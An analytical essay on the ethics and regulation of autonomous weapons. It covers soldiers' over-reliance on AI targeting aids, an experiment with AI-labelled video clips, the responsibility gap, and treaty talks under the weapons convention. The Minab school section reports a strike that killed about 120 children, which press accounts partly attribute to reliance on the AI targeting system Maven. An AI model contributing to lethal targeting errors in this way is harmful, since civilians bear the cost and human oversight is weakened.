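There is good reason to worry that soldiers will rely too much on machines. Neads and colleagues cite research in which people who took recommendations from a system they trusted tended to err about as often as the system did. Some of the Australian officers feared that "weak-minded officers" would leave command to the software. Others thought an officer might be afraid to overrule it in case he later had to justify himself in court. One possible safeguard is software that supplies information without recommending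 options, though Ryan's rule would permit it to recommend them.

Most of the officers' own stories, though, were about systems that people ignored. Many concerned the battle management system, a digital network that shows commanders where their units are. One artillery officer said nobody above captain would use it, because they lacked the training. Another remembered a brigade commander on Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2017 who was committed to the system. He didn't notice that his staff kept working in the traditional way and used it to make what amounted to a slideshow for him.

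The officers also generally doubted that minor training reforms would change how Australian commanders behave, and they thought career courses had little influence at higher ranks. One described how hard it was to find a single clear week to train staff on the battle management system. Another said that trust in a human-machine team "needs to come from practice and lived experience". These are the views of only seventeen officers, and a digital map is much simpler than a drone that picks targets. Still, their experience suggests that Ryan's courses would do less good than long exercises with the actual equipment, including exercises in which it fails.

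Younger officers have doubts as well. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019. According to The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with*, most of the 800 participants were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the most autonomous robots. Their reluctance may be reasonable rather than a prejudice for teachers to correct. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment in which American troops' willingness to work with AI depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations, which are roughly what soldiers should weigh.

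In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Australian Army Journal* (2026), Ned Dobos and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how people acted, whereas surveys record what people say they would do. The 81 participants were trainee officers from the same academy, and nearly half had taken a course in military ethics. Each played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless, and they could shoot by clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips, objects on the screen had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of the labels were wrong.

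The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The participants seem to have relied on their own eyes, and they often misjudged what they saw. In the sharper footage of one series, the published estimates imply that they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, so they usually shot him when he was holding a camera. (This calculation treats the statistical model as an ordinary logit and holds the other features of the clips at their averages.) The estimated benefit of a correct label in that footage was zero. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

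Dobos and colleagues had warned the participants that the labels might be wrong, and they think this may have led some to disregard the labels. If so, this is a problem for Ryan's remedy of education, because a warning about fallible AI is a small piece of education. It may have protected these trainees from the bad labels but also made the good ones useless. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it cannot show whether this happened. It also cannot test Ryan's fear about losing the skill of thinking, which would take years of use to show up.

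Over-reliance could still be a problem despite this result. The trainees could see the scene for themselves and had one decision to make at a time, with about 20 seconds for each clip. The operator with 60 drones would have a quarter of that time, and after a few minutes he might be glad to accept the software's labels without checking them. Better training could teach him which of the software's mistakes to look for, but whether he has time to look depends on how many drones he has to supervise. It may be more useful to educate whoever decides that number.

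## How do Ryan's ethics of killing compare with the case for a ban?

Ryan has explained why soldiers should limit killing more clearly than what a machine may do. In his early 2026 interview with Technology and Security, he said that armed forces must keep to the values of the society they serve, and he gave five reasons for restraint. Soldiers should kill only as many people as they need to, "not as many people as you want to". They should not deliberately kill civilians, a principle he takes from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. An army that does not murder prisoners gives its own captured soldiers a better chance of surviving. A country's conduct in war affects its reputation and how it sees itself. Finally, restraint protects "the souls of our soldiers", because killing weighs on the person who does it, which Ryan called the largest single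 cause of combat stress.

He was not talking about autonomous weapons at that point, and most of these reasons do not require a person to choose each target. The rule about necessary killing is about how many people die, so a machine that killed fewer than a soldier would satisfy it better. The rule about civilians forbids killing them deliberately, and a drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier has no intentions. The people who launched it may have been careless, but carelessness is a different wrong from deliberate killing. A country's reputation depends on what people will tolerate, which can change.

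Ryan's concern for soldiers' souls may even be a reason to favour autonomous weapons. If killing harms the soldier who does it, an army could spare him that harm by letting a machine pick the target. Ryan does not draw this conclusion. One could reply that an army loses a restraint on killing when killing troubles nobody in it, but that argument is about protecting the victims rather than the soldiers Ryan was discussing.

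His point about prisoners gives more support to human control. A soldier who wants to surrender may drop his rifle, raise his hands or wave a shirt, and a drone pilot who sees him on camera can hold fire. A machine would have to recognise all of these gestures, sometimes in smoke or at night. If it often failed, enemy soldiers would learn that surrender was useless, and they would have less reason to spare the people they captured. Ryan did not say this himself. It is an inference from his reason, and it applies only to weapons that attack people, not to guns that shoot down missiles.

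### Tokyo and the least awful option

Ryan then qualified his principles with the example of the American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which by his figure killed 100,000 people in one night. He called the raid repulsive to modern sensibilities but "the best choice of lots of awful choices at that time". In his view, ethics in war sometimes means choosing the least awful option, especially when a nation's survival is at stake.

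Tokyo is a poor example of this. By March 1945 Japan was losing the war, and nobody doubted that the United States would survive. Ryan did not say what the other awful choices were. The Americans could have kept trying to hit individual factories, or relied more on blockade, and a defender of the raid has to show that these would have led to more deaths in the end. The raid is also hard to reconcile with his rule about civilians, since the bombers deliberately burned crowded residential districts.

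The raid is also an awkward case for anyone who expects human control to produce restraint, because people planned it, approved it, flew the aircraft and released the bombs. Campaigners can answer that human control is necessary but not sufficient, and that they want it in addition to the laws of war.

A ban would have to hold in the emergencies Ryan has in mind. A government about to lose a war could use his reasoning to justify releasing drones that hunt soldiers unsupervised. However, the same reasoning could support a treaty if a world where every army had such drones looked worse than one where some armies went without. Ryan also accepts at least one rule with no exceptions, since he would never give AI control of nuclear weapons. His defence of the Tokyo raid therefore does not show whether he would support a ban.

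Ryan's remarks about AI bring him closer to the campaigners. He says that AI has no stake in a decision and no empathy. SafeGround, an Australian disarmament group, similarly objects in *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that machines "cannot comprehend the value of human life". Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic argue, according to *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), that these weapons would violate human dignity as well as the rights to life and to a remedy. On the dignity argument, nobody should be killed because a sensor reading matched a pattern, without any person having considered whether they should be. This objection would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

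Ryan draws a much narrower conclusion from a similar premise, applying it to decisions about strategy and policy, while the campaigners apply it to every attack on a person. The campaigners' position also has a difficulty, because a gunner who shells a map reference, like someone who launches a searching drone, may not know who is there. They can reply that the gunner has at least decided to attack that place at that moment, whereas the person launching the drone leaves the place and time open. This is a difference of degree, and it shrinks as the search area gets smaller.

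### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, made the best-known argument about the responsibility gap in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He argued that people can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an advanced autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make mistakes, and they cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do. The officer who sent it did not choose these victims and could not have predicted that the machine would. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that if none of them is responsible, armies should not use the weapon.

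Lawyers have a more practical version of the worry. Human Rights Watch (2025) says it would be hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine he cannot understand, or to sue the programmers and developers.

The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable. According to an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, there is no gap because people authorise the weapon and decide how and where to use it, so their state is accountable for what follows. Ryan's demand in 2018 that humans stay responsible for robots is closer to this reply than to Sparrow's argument, but he does not explain how a court or an army should meet it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 270 organisations that campaigns for a ban, made the same demand in March, when it told diplomats that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It added that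 people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control, a condition that Ryan does not state.

An example with invented numbers shows how far commanders can be held responsible for a drone's mistakes. An army tests a drone that attacks riflemen and finds that it picks the wrong person once in every hundred attacks. The army then uses it 10,000 times. It can expect about a hundred mistakes, even though it can't predict which attacks will go wrong. Whoever accepted that error rate is morally responsible for those deaths, even without knowing who would die. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because a court usually tries a person for a particular killing, not for accepting an error rate. The moral judgment also depends on the army knowing the error rate. If the drone behaves differently in a burning village than it did on the test range, the officers who launched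 it may not have known what risk they were accepting. They could still be at fault for using a weapon they did not understand.

In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow says it was not clear to him that the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike was fully autonomous, because people had decided to attack gas tanks and had picked the petrol station. He compares it with the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that circles until somebody switches on an air-defence radar and then dives on the radar. Responsibility for the result is easier to assign the more narrowly people fix the target beforehand. Sparrow supports a ban, but he finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle.

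Michael Robillard goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), a philosophical defence of such weapons. He thinks Sparrow's argument is incoherent because it needs a machine that makes real moral decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine only carries out what people built into it, the decisions are theirs, and autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. This is persuasive about present-day drones, but it does not help much in practice when several hundred engineers, testers and officers each contributed a little to one death.

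Responsibility may also involve more than finding someone to blame. Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces the word to a Latin verb for making a pledge, and understands it as a relation in which people answer to one another as human beings and not as data points. She thinks that debates about "responsible AI" have mostly become debates about legal compliance, and that the gap remains open. On her view, a general who accepts full legal liability for a drone's victims could still have failed them.

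### The school in Minab

A person's approval alone does not close the gap. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press accounts citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

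The software's role in the strike is still uncertain. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November and that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

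If so, the strike met the requirement that a human decide. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many people worked on them at once and analysts may have prepared some of them long before. Whoever approved this target needed to know that the information was old, and requiring their approval did not ensure that they did. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike either, because Maven is a decision-support system. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) makes the same distinction, linking American military AI in Iran to serious civilian harm under the heading of "military AI more broadly".

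Campaigners have long said that control means more than approval. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who then coordinated the campaign, listed what control requires in SafeGround's *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020). The operator has to understand the surroundings, how the weapon works and what it might treat as a target, and needs time to think. The weapon has to be predictable and reliable, and the operator should be able to intervene after launch. People also have to limit where and for how long the weapon operates and what it can attack. Someone who approves a strike based on outdated intelligence does not meet the first requirement, even though he is in the loop.

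### What the campaigners want

In that interview, Wareham called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The demands are now more specific. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use for the rest. It says explicitly that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

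Human Rights Watch asks for much the same. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also calls for a ban on systems that target people, citing the loss of dignity and the danger of biased algorithms. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban anti-personnel systems, and thinks one year is enough to negotiate a treaty.

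These rules would leave many autonomous weapons legal. A ship could keep its automatic gun for shooting down missiles. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a harder case. A ban on targeting people might not have covered it, because it was looking for propane tanks, but limits on where such weapons may operate could have kept it out of a city.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have already banned blinding lasers. Their expert group finished a draft in Geneva on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the draft affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version does not mention ethics,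 predictability, reliability or explainability. Earlier versions did not include a ban on anti-personnel weapons either, because the expert group had not taken up that demand.

The convention's 128 members met again in November and agreed on the 21st to spend two years working out an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. Campaigners were disappointed because the decision does not commit anyone to binding rules. On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which again called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

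The members decide by consensus, so one objector can hold up the rest. According to Stop Killer Robots, a state can get around this by sending a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General, and a negotiating conference follows if at least 65 members agree. Human Rights Watch counted 70 members in favour of negotiations by September. If all 70 backed this procedure, they could start negotiations without American or Russian consent, but neither country would be likely to join the resulting treaty.

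Australia has helped to slow the move towards a treaty. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* reports that it joined ten other countries, including the United States, Britain and Russia, in opposing a pre-emptive ban. Australia accepts lethal autonomous weapons if they are not designed for use against civilians or without "meaningful human intervention". Human Rights Watch reports that Australia told the UN General Assembly the time was "not yet ripe" to negotiate binding rules, and contrasts this with Australia's part in the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. In a November 2025 working paper, Australia (2025) praised the expert group and promised to help it succeed, but did not call for a treaty. Byrne (2026), in *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, thinks the government seems unwilling to accept any limits. That goes a little too far, because Australia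 has set conditions and did not block the November decision.

### Ryan and the campaigners, point by point

Ryan does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports a ban or a treaty. His silence is not evidence that he opposes one. His government's record isn't either, because he no longer serves it and speaks for himself. The table lists the ICRC among the campaigners.

| Issue | Ryan | Campaigners | Result |
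|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that target people | Asked in 2018 who or what should decide, and left it undecided | Prohibit them | No stated view from Ryan |
| Unpredictable systems | Wants reliable machines that soldiers understand, but has proposed no prohibition | Prohibit them | Agreement on the aim, no stated view from Ryan on a ban |
| AI control of nuclear weapons | Never | No separate demand in their 2026 papers | No stated view from the campaigners, though their principles point the same way |
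| Human approval of each attack | Expects computers to make more tactical decisions, but has not said whether approval should be compulsory | Not for every weapon, but no machine may choose to attack a person | No stated view from Ryan, possible disagreement |
| A binding treaty | Has not said | Negotiate one now | No stated view from Ryan |

The ICRC would let some weapons select and strike targets without anyone's approval, provided that people limit them tightly, so it could accept the guns and air-defence systems Ryan has used as precedents. He and the ICRC are most likely to disagree about attacks on people, if those are among the "critical decisions" that Ryan thought armies would want to entrust to machines.

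### Should a treaty forbid weapons that attack people?

The campaigners' case is strongest when limited to autonomous weapons that attack people. An army that gave these up could keep missile defences, remotely piloted drones and, within limits, weapons that hunt tanks. A tank has a distinctive shape and is nearly always a military object, but whether a man is a lawful target can depend on what he is doing, whether he is wounded and whether he has just put up his hands. Once autonomous weapons that attack people became cheap, armed groups and police forces could buy them too. Wareham pointed out that landmines maimed or killed hundreds of thousands of people before governments banned them, and she wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons before they caused similar harm. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* also argues more generally that security depends on respect for law rooted in moral principle,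 not on military superiority.

The strongest argument against a ban uses the example of a brigade that is about to be overrun. Its radios are jammed, and enemy infantry are crossing a field that all civilians have left. The brigade can send drones to attack anyone in the field, shell it, or retreat. The law allows the shelling. Yet shells, like the drones, would kill people whom nobody had individually chosen, and they would not stop for someone trying to surrender. If the drones killed fewer wounded and surrendering soldiers than the shells would, a ban would lead to more of the unnecessary killing that Ryan condemns.

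Supporters of a ban also have to show that armies would obey it. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that states regulate weapons only when they share an interest in doing so, and that they do not at present. Inspectors would also have trouble, because a drone that needs approval and one that does not may differ only in software. ThePrint reports that several European members have left even the landmine treaty, the campaigners' favourite precedent, because of threats from Russia. But a treaty can do some good even if not every state obeys it. Wareham credits the landmine treaty with a remarkable fall in casualties, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

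The brigade example is a good argument against an absolute ban, but it depends on the field having no civilians and on the drones being better than shells at sparing men who surrender. Nobody has shown in combat that they are. A treaty could allow an exception for ground that civilians have left, but the army that wanted to use the drones would usually be the one deciding whether the civilians had gone.
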